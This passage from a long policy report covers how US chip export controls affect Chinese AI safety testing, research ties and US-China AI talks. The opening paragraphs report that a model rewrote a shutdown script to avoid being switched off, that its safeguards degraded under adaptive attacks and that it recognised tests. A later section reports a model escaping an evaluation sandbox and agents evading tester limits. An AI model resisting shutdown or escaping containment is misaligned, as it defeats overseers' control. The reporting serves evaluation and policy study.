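Its safeguards were less reassuring. When attackers adapted to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the guardrails out. To avoid being switched off, the model rewrote a shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant tests without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

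Concordia warns against taking the shutdown figures at face value because the model often showed signs of recognising well-known tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or go along with an obviously artificial story. Concordia also published the evaluation late, 15 weeks after the date in the model's name. A bad result at that point can still warn users of an open-weight model, but the release cannot be undone.

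### Why do companies test so little?

Chinese companies have promised more safety work than they have shown. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments similar to those AI companies from around the world had made in Seoul that May. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed the Chinese commitments in July 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

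Sheehan said in spring 2026, in the ChinaTalk conversation *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, that Chinese testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near the level that it is in the US labs". He blames the state's compulsory reviews. Chinese labs have so many requirements to meet, he said, that they do not add voluntary tests, while American labs, which historically faced few, put their energy into voluntary testing.

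Public scorecards can't measure this gap precisely. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on catastrophic risk, had seven reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades relied largely on public material and that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. A company that tests in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does, would get little credit. No company, including the American leaders, got better than a C- for existential safety, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause.

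Besides Sheehan's explanation, Chinese companies may test little because they lack compute, because regulators don't ask for these tests, or because the companies don't think the risks are serious. Each explanation predicts a different response to a change in policy:

| If the main cause is | More chips would bring | Lighter content reviews would bring | A legal duty to test would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
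| Scarce compute | More testing | Little change | More testing, but slower releases |
| Compulsory reviews crowding out voluntary tests | Little change | More testing | More testing, with more strain on staff |
| Weak demand from regulators | Little change | Little change | More testing |
| Low concern about the risks | Little change | Little change | The minimum needed to pass |

Sheehan's explanation is plausible for staff time, because the people who prepare thousands of content questions could otherwise write tests for dangerous capabilities. It is less plausible for compute, because running those questions takes very little. Light regulation also doesn't guarantee openness about safety. Elon Musk's xAI, an American company that faces neither Chinese content reviews nor chip controls, didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey either. That is only one survey, but it is a reason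 to doubt that removing either the reviews or the controls would be enough to make Chinese developers open about safety.

The evidence for weak demand is stronger. CAICT's tests are voluntary, outside assessments are optional, and Chinese rules don't require developers to regularly attack their own frontier models to find weaknesses. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped shape Chinese AI rules, says frontier regulation depends mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. If Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance, as Graylin found, they will run few tests beyond those regulators require.

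Weak demand and crowding out are partly the same explanation, because the state asks for a great deal of content testing and very little testing for catastrophic risk. The state could address weak demand by adding a requirement to test for catastrophic risk, whereas addressing crowding out would mean cutting existing content-testing requirements.

Beliefs about risk probably matter too, but experts disagree about what they are. Sheehan offered a "half-baked" theory that Chinese officials worry less about AI-assisted terrorism because they don't expect foreign terrorists to attack China. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China policy, rejected this in the same conversation. He described the Party under Xi Jinping as obsessed with worst cases, and suggested that its officials doubted AI added much to existing dangers. Both men were describing officials, and company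 managers may think differently.

Those beliefs may be changing. Sheehan called Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, a "bomb" for the Chinese debate, though his contacts disagreed about how worried officials were. In July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should always remain under human control. By October ByteDance had a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's newsletter.

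DeepSeek's decision to commission an evaluation is the best evidence that access to compute alone does not determine whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities. The company faced the same export controls as its competitors and still paid for tests in five dangerous areas. It might have wanted to reassure foreign customers or European regulators. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Concordia AI took part in a European workshop on requirements for outside evaluators. A shortage of chips may still limit how much a company tests.

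### Foreign tests of Chinese models

Foreign testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't need permission to examine open-weight Chinese models. They can usually get advanced chips legally, so a chip shortage in China doesn't limit their testing of these models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which American and British government testers evaluated in 2026, caused the most alarm. In August the model bypassed a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to contain it, at the British institute, according to The Straits Times. A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had also gotten past limits that their testers meant to enforce. An agent may break out simply to finish its task, so the incident doesn't show that escape was the model's goal. A Chinese institute that tests such models needs secure facilities and skilled engineers as well as chips.

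Some foreign testing has been cooperative. Singapore worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But most foreign testing of open models happens after release, too late to fix the copies already downloaded.

Chinese testers have no such access to closed American models, and more chips would not change that. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

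### Where more chips would help

Concordia AI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by sending it questions online and reading the answers. Most of the computation ran on the provider's chips, so Concordia did not need to own a large cluster. A thorough set of agent tests costs about $36,000 per model, so testing 20 models would cost about $720,000, roughly 1 percent of the British institute's initial annual budget. Shanghai AI Lab could presumably afford that, but CnAISDA has no budget of its own and could not pay to test even one model.

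Chips would matter more for testing what a malicious user could do by retraining a model. Standard methods for retraining all 1.6 trillion of V4 Pro's parameters need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 25,600 gigabytes in total, which would require at least 182 H200s. Partial fine-tuning needs far fewer chips, but a tester who uses only that might underestimate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

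Concordia tests models by sending them questions, which cannot show how dangerous a model could become if someone retrained it. Its tests without guardrails show how the unmodified model behaves, which is a lower bound on the danger from an open-weight release. Concordia presents the method as a sign of its independence from DeepSeek and does not attribute it to a lack of chips.

No published account shows a Chinese evaluator cancelling or shrinking a dangerous-capability test because of the chip controls. The closest thing to direct testimony is a claim Graylin heard in Shanghai that the controls leave companies' laboratories with less compute for testing. A shortage could still affect Shanghai AI Lab, whose testers may have to share chips with the teams that train its models. The lab also lacks legal authority over other developers, but granting that authority is up to the Chinese government.

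The Chinese government could also supply the 182 H200s for the retraining test. Roughly 600,000 H200s were reportedly held up in Hong Kong in November 2026. Alternatively, an evaluator might be able to rent the chips abroad from a data centre with few other Chinese customers, because 182 H200s have about a quarter of the computing power at which the new American rule requires a licence for remote access.

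## Have Chinese safety researchers been cut off from colleagues abroad?

Chinese safety researchers still work with colleagues abroad, but working directly with Americans has become harder. They continue to co-author papers with Americans, and in 2026 they helped write two major international reports on AI safety. The chip controls do not forbid any of this work. The Entity List, visa policy and Chinese government decisions have probably done more than the chip controls to keep researchers apart, and several of these pressures began well before the controls were introduced in October 2022.

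### Joint papers

China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American safety papers and was still first in 2022, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The paper leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so its figures cover less than three months of the chip controls. Researchers must have started most of the papers from those months before the first rule came out. The figures therefore provide a baseline but can't show how the controls affected co-authorship.

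China's first place is also less remarkable than it looks. Bucknall and colleagues took their figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 30 percent of about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an author at an American organisation and 12 percent had one at a Chinese organisation, the second-highest share. An American who picked foreign partners at random would therefore work with Chinese researchers more often than with those of any other country.

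ETO also defines safety very broadly. Twelve percent of its 45,000 articles is about 5,400, or 75 a month. Concordia AI, counting more strictly, found about 22 Chinese safety papers a month from April 2023 to November 2025, even though the field was busier by then. So many of the joint papers may be about ordinary reliability or security.

Newer counts cover AI research in general. Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, reports that WIRED counted 134 US-Chinese collaborations among 4,497 papers at one of the largest AI conferences in 2024, and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Without a matching count from before the controls, nobody can tell whether 3 percent is low.

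Longer records suggest that the slowdown started before the first chip rule. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). ETO data show joint AI papers still growing by about 3 percent from 2020 to 2021, more slowly than before. The findings may differ because the two sources use different databases, and because the share of papers that are joint can fall while their number rises.

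A fall in the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors is also weak evidence that researchers have been shut out. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that this share fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 subjects it examined, including by 2.7 percentage points in engineering, 11.5 in neuroscience and 17.3 in psychology. If technology restrictions were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. The study attributes much of the decline to the growth of research within China. For example, a university that goes from 30 joint papers out of 100 to 60 out of 300 has doubled its foreign collaboration, but the share has dropped from 30 to 20 percent.

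### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

The US Commerce Department has added two organisations active in international safety work to its Entity List. One of them, Zhipu (Z.ai), signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The department listed Zhipu and several subsidiaries in January 2025, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis.

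The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted Chinese and Western scientists for a safety dialogue in March 2024. A year later, the US Commerce Department added the academy to its Entity List, as part of a group it accused of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for customers close to the Chinese military.

Neither accusation concerned safety research, but taking part in international safety work didn't protect either organisation. Other Chinese laboratories could conclude that such work wins them no goodwill in Washington. There is little sign that Zhipu itself reached that conclusion, since it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for extra safety evaluation in August 2026, 19 months after its listing.

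A listing restricts the goods, software and technical information that Americans can send an organisation, but it doesn't forbid talking to its staff. US export rules generally exempt published information and basic research that is intended for publication. An American professor can therefore download Zhipu's models, discuss them with the company's engineers at a conference and write a public paper with those engineers about deception in AI agents. But sending Zhipu a company's unpublished testing software might require a licence.

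Whether export controls apply is unclear more often for safety evaluation than for most AI research. Evaluators keep some test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and they may withhold details of an attack because publishing them would help criminals. Research meant to stay secret can't rely on the exemption for published work. A lawyer may have to decide whether the material is controlled at all, and a university may prefer not to pay for that advice.

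Bucknall and colleagues note that universities also ask staff to check foreign partners against government lists. An administrator who finds a match learns that some restriction exists, but not whether it affects a joint paper. Refusing the project is the easy choice, because the administrator would take the blame for a violation but rarely for turning down a paper. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China.

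Ren Mengye of New York University told the same magazine that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Ren had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. The 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025 show that collaborations still happen, but that count doesn't include any projects that people abandoned or never proposed.

### Four days at NeurIPS

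On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS went further than the law required. It announced in its new handbook that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, and linked to a government database that included dozens of Chinese organisations. China had a lot to lose, because the year before it had presented more papers at the conference than the United States, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor.

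The organisers withdrew the policy four days later. In an apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said the database covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The organisers had meant to apply only a narrower sanctions list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The engineering society IEEE made a similar mistake in 2019, before the chip controls existed, when it barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers. It dropped the ban within days.

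The Chinese response lasted longer than the ban. The China Association for Science and Technology said in its *Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the reversal, that it would stop funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stop recognising papers accepted there. It kept to this position after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

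A researcher in Beijing who stayed away from NeurIPS this year may therefore have done so because of a handbook error in the United States or academic politics in China. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Comparing the number of Chinese papers with last year's would roughly show how many people stayed away. Not everyone did, since this year's organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group.

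### Institutes, models and clusters

China was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. DigiChina reported three theories about China's absence, none involving a shortage of chips: Chinese officials had been slow to create an institute, the organisers wanted only like-minded governments, or Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

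Because of this absence, Chinese evaluators missed a pilot exercise in which the network's members tested models together. Joint testing helps institutes find out why two laboratories get different scores for the same system. The network's priorities have since changed. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, it had dropped "safety" from its name by December 2025, six months after the American institute did.

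American AI companies restrict Chinese users more than the chip controls require. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate, so a safety researcher at such a company's Singapore office can't become a Claude customer under Anthropic's terms.

Chinese companies sometimes refuse American models too. Alibaba banned internal use of Claude after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua.

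These barriers are incomplete. Chinese researchers can still query some closed American models, and Meta's open Llama model appeared in 106 Chinese papers at NeurIPS in 2025, according to Knight. Few outsiders of any nationality get to test a closed model before its release or without its safeguards.

The chip controls are a more plausible cause of secrecy about computing clusters. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 large AI systems. China had 15 percent of the systems' total computing power and the United States about 75 percent, though the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The researchers say Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this did not affect the study's coverage.

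Companies have a reason to keep clusters of restricted Nvidia chips secret, since announcing one invites questions about how they got the chips. They also hide clusters from competitors, so the export controls may not be the only reason for the secrecy. Among safety researchers, the secrecy mainly hinders those working on how to check compliance with future agreements. A team studying how to verify the size of a training run needs realistic information about the machines used, which the owners of secret clusters are unlikely to provide.

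### Working on the same reports

Chinese researchers remain involved in the main efforts to summarise what scientists know about AI risk. The International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on the capabilities and dangers of general-purpose AI. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, worked with the European Union and the United Nations on its first, interim edition, published in May 2024. Chinese experts also took part in the 2026 edition, more than three years after the first chip rule. Xiao uses the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and effects on society as a whole) to propose an agenda for talks between the governments.

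*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) is even stronger evidence of contact. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

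Other contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, so a listing doesn't exclude a company's staff from this kind of work. The contributors include nobody from Zhipu or the Beijing Academy, but also nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The meeting also partly made up for China's absence from the institutes' network. Staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and EU bodies contributed to the report, and Singapore's own institute published it. Nobody from the American institute is listed as a contributor. Chinese evaluators could therefore discuss testing with several of the network's members, although they didn't test a model together.

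In the Singapore Consensus, contributors agreed that several problems need more research, including the safety of open-weight models and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. They spoke for themselves rather than their employers. Bucknall and colleagues would call this kind of agreement coordination, in which people share goals but pursue them separately. They reserve "collaboration" for joint work, such as running a test together, and the Consensus is much weaker evidence of that.

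Western ideas about AI safety also reach Chinese readers through the media, even without meetings. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. The Chinese summaries were mostly credible and conveyed the essays' urgency, though they often avoided discussing competition with the United States and control by the Communist Party.

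Reading foreign work is still a poor substitute for doing research together. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* bases the finding in its title on data about more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers. Some of the advantage of collaboration may arise because successful scientists find foreign partners more easily, so the loss from ending a typical partnership could be smaller than the comparison suggests.

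### Which policy keeps people apart?

Other pressures on collaboration began in the four years before the chip controls. From 2018 until February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. Since June 2020, the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support China's military technology programme. Scientists told The Wire China that visas and the legacy of the China Initiative were among the obstacles to working together.

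China also imposed its own restrictions. On 1 September 2022, five weeks before the first chip rule, it began requiring a government security review before companies could send "important" data or large amounts of personal data abroad. A Chinese company that wanted to share users' conversations with its chatbot with a foreign safety team could need official approval, regardless of which chips the company used. Beijing relaxed some of these rules in March 2024.

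The pandemic distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. China reopened its borders in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule, so research travel could grow quickly even if the controls discouraged it. A simple count of visits or joint papers before and after October 2022 would combine the effects of all these changes.

Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have "increasingly limited" opportunities to meet directly, and recommends meeting online or in third countries. Xiao says experts should be able to take part without fearing trouble for their employers or difficulties with future travel. Xiao wants more dialogue and gives no numbers, but the account fits those from American universities, and it describes fear of political consequences rather than a lack of chips.

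A chip shortage could encourage some collaboration. A Chinese researcher who can't run a large experiment at home has an extra reason to find a partner in Singapore or London who can run it on a cluster there and send back the results. The November 2026 rule on remote access probably wouldn't stop this, since few academic safety studies come near its threshold. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the chip rules and the Entity List may have opposite effects on joint research.

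The Entity List's effect would be easier to isolate because the US added organisations to it on different dates. Researchers could count the foreign co-authors on papers from Zhipu and the Beijing Academy before and after early 2025, and compare the change with that at similar Chinese organisations that stayed off the list. If only the listed organisations lost partners, the listings would be the most likely cause. If both groups lost them, visas, Chinese rules or the general political climate would be better explanations. They would also need to count American co-authors separately, because a listed organisation might replace a partner in California with one in Singapore.

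### Topics that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research two rivals could pursue together without much danger to either. They considered four risks. Joint work could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then rated four areas of work:

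| Area | More dangerous AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

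Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Such a check rarely makes the system more capable, because it only confirms something the developer already knows. The two sides can also limit what each learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance.

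Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself, or a partner could build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. The researchers suggest developing these tools in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

Protocols are written rules and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Writing them mostly requires knowledge both sides already have, so neither needs to reveal secrets. Governments can still try to shape a standard to favour their own industry.

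Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of hacking or biological skills draws on sensitive expertise. Testers also try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a developer can use the same methods to improve it. But joint tests for false or biased answers would reveal much less than joint tests for help with weapons, and the researchers don't advise rivals to avoid evaluations altogether.

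The ratings are judgments, and some of the researchers who made them work for organisations that promote international dialogue. The researchers also didn't compare the benefits of each area. Protocols score best partly because writing them involves the least contact with AI systems, but an agreed protocol is of little use if nobody can test whether a model meets it.

Chip controls interfere least with protocols and verification, the two areas rated safest, because writing protocols and developing many verification methods takes little compute. Verification that relies on features inside the chips is an exception, because researchers may need design details that the United States restricts or companies keep secret. Chinese safety researchers who are short of chips would benefit most from a shared international computing cluster, but that falls under infrastructure, which got the worst ratings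 of the four areas because a partner could use the same machines to build something dangerous.

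## What have the controls done to official talks between Washington and Beijing?

The chip controls have irritated Beijing and given its officials a grievance, but no tightening so far has stopped the two presidents from meeting. It is much harder to tell whether the controls have made official (Track I) talks on AI risk less productive. American and Chinese officials are publicly known to have held only two formal sessions on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026, and little has been published about either.

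### San Francisco and Geneva

The Biden administration asked for the talks. Julian Gewirtz, then senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalled on ChinaTalk that Beijing's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials did not want to discuss AI safety while competition was intensifying, and they were unhappy with the export controls. Gewirtz said they agreed once they saw that other countries expected the two leading AI powers to act and that they would give up little by talking. He isn't sure whether the Americans persuaded them or "wore them down".

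President Biden and President Xi agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, soon after two new American restrictions. Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI in August, and BIS had tightened the chip rules four weeks before the meeting. Gewirtz's account is still good evidence that the controls made Beijing more reluctant to talk, because Gewirtz served in the administration that imposed them and had no obvious motive to blame them.

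American and Chinese envoys met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own summary. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) quotes the American summary, which described "candid and constructive" discussions of how each country approached AI safety. The United States also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without explaining what misuse it meant.

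China's readout was similarly polite about the exchange of views and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. But it also recorded a formal protest at American "restrictions and repression", as translated in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government's website carries. Keaten and Chan translate the phrase as "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese word *daya* (打压) can mean either repression or pressure.

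Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China at the National Security Council, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts to a meeting, where they set out the risks the two countries most clearly shared, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Chinese readout supports part of this account, since it came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and included the complaint.

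McGuire concludes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. That conclusion suits the policy McGuire advocates, which is to talk only about safety while tightening the controls. There is also a more ordinary explanation for why China sent diplomats. China had no national AI safety institute in May 2024, and a foreign ministry would normally lead the first session of a dialogue that two presidents had arranged.

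The two officials also disagree about who wanted the talks. McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue", while Gewirtz describes months of persuasion. They may be describing different periods. Chinese officials could have been reluctant in 2023 and more interested later, perhaps after noticing that a safety dialogue gave them another place to argue about chips.

At the least, discussing the controls took up part of a short meeting. Nobody has published enough about the rest of the meeting to show whether the Chinese side would have discussed dangerous models in more detail without the controls.

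### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This remains the most specific statement about the dangers of AI that the two governments have jointly put in writing. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the statement to the Geneva session six months earlier. The timing makes that plausible, but the newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, favours dialogue and gives no details of how the session led to the statement.

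The statement says only that a person must decide whether to launch, so software may still sort radar warnings or suggest targets to that person. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University whose views the newsletter summarises, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines. The statement isn't binding either. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was not a formal agreement.

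The Lima statement was also easy to agree to, because neither country had to give up a chip, a model or a weapon, and neither had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. McGuire calls the statement sensible but thinks nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would forgo. An agreement to hold back a powerful model until it had passed certain tests would require much larger concessions, so the success in Lima is weak evidence about whether the controls would hinder such an agreement.

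BIS issued its next big package of export controls, on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, 16 days after the Lima statement. Beijing did not disown the statement in response. In May 2026, Sun still treated it as a foundation to build on and proposed that Britain, France and Russia join it.

### Why the talks stopped

The two governments held no second session for 28 months after Geneva. The most obvious possible causes are the chip controls, the dispute over Taiwan and the change of government in Washington, which could explain different parts of the gap.

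The controls were certainly a grievance for Beijing, but they were already in force when it agreed to talk in 2023 and when it sent envoys to Geneva, so their existence alone can't explain why the talks then stopped. New restrictions might explain it, but the December 2024 package, the AI Diffusion Rule and the blacklisting of Zhipu all came within about two months at the end of Biden's term. By then, more than six months had already passed without a second session. Neither Gewirtz nor McGuire says that Beijing refused a second session because of chips.

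Taiwan is a better explanation for those six months. On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation, and it blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Officials who refused to discuss missiles were probably not eager to discuss limits on AI, which McGuire thinks Beijing would regard as a form of arms control. He traces Beijing's distrust of arms control to Chinese military strategists who believe the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions in such negotiations. Still, the suspension did not prevent the nuclear statement four months later. The approaching American election also gave both sides a reason to wait.

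From January 2025 the main obstacle was in Washington. "The United States didn't even want it," Gewirtz said of a safety dialogue in the first part of Donald Trump's second term. Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety during that period. Gewirtz worked for Trump's opponents and may be biased, but Vance's public remarks support the claim. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

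The Trump administration allowed H20 sales again in July 2025 and announced H200 sales that December, but no AI dialogue followed either decision. Trump and Xi settled a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 without arranging talks on AI risk. If chips had been the main obstacle, talks should have become easier when the controls loosened, so their absence also points to Washington's lack of interest.

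The truce contains the clearest case of a control affecting diplomacy. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered thousands of subsidiaries. China responded in October with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and much military equipment. After Busan both sides backed off. The United States agreed to delay its rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The presidents still met, but the dispute gave them a more urgent problem than AI safety to discuss.

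### Mythos and the return to talks

Some Chinese experts were asking for official talks to resume before Washington was interested. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for this at Davos in January 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who helped build CnAISDA, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, though neither she nor Zhao spoke for the government.

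American officials changed their minds in April, when Anthropic began briefing them on its Mythos model. Gewirtz considers the change "directly tied" to those briefings. The model could find and exploit serious security flaws, so a danger that had only been predicted was now real. Chinese developers were likely to have a comparable model within months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, the Carnegie Endowment noted just before the next summit.

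Mythos probably wasn't enough on its own. The trade truce had restored regular contact between the leaders, who expected to meet up to four times in 2026 and needed things to announce at their summits. If the same model had appeared during the tariff war in April 2025, it might have led only to a tighter chip rule. In May 2026, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie thought the Americans were the ones pushing to put AI on the agenda, though he stressed that he had no inside information.

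Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Trump and Bessent at first confirmed the news only in interviews. When Fox News asked Trump whether there was any agreement on guardrails, he replied, "We talked about it."

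Bessent was more enthusiastic. He counted talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, and said their aim would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. That aim avoids the hardest disagreements because neither government would have to limit itself.

Chinese scholars wanted a broader agenda, and some raised the controls indirectly. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but warned that China would not be "folded passively" into rules written by the United States alone. Cai also objected to using AI security as a reason to restrict cloud services, open-source models and scientific exchange. If Chinese officials share that view, they may find it hard to discuss a model's dangers without also discussing who is allowed to rent the chips to train it.

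Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to start. Neither government has explained the delay. BIS restated its licence requirement for the foreign units of Chinese companies in May, but no public evidence links that guidance to the delay.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

The first session took place on 20 September 2026, during trade talks in the United States between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Four days later, China's Ministry of Commerce described it as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

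In Geneva, the Foreign Ministry represented China and the National Security Council represented the United States. The new dialogue belongs to the officials who negotiate tariffs, rare earths and market access. This gives it powerful backers and frequent meetings. It also puts AI safety in the same negotiations as the chip controls, so either side can more easily trade one for the other or hold up one because of the other. McGuire had advised the administration to tell Beijing in advance that the dialogue would not cover export controls.

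Bessent told CNBC that he wanted both countries to agree on the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and non-state hackers. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026), he also said the two sides had agreed on an emergency line for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen about two months later.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries would set up an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of the eight items mentions chips or export controls.

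The American text is almost identical, apart from two details. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, throughout. It said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

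The incident channel is the more practical of the two promises. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital or a power company in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. For this to work, both sides need to know which events to report, how quickly and to whom. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would count as serious enough or what each government would have to tell the other.

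Even so, the two governments had gone further than some well-informed observers expected. In May Sheehan had "very low expectations" of a bargain in which each side would call the other as soon as something went wrong, and he hoped instead for quiet technical exchanges about how to test models. By September the governments had agreed to set up a channel for such calls, but not yet on when to use it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

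### Shenzhen, three days after a new rule

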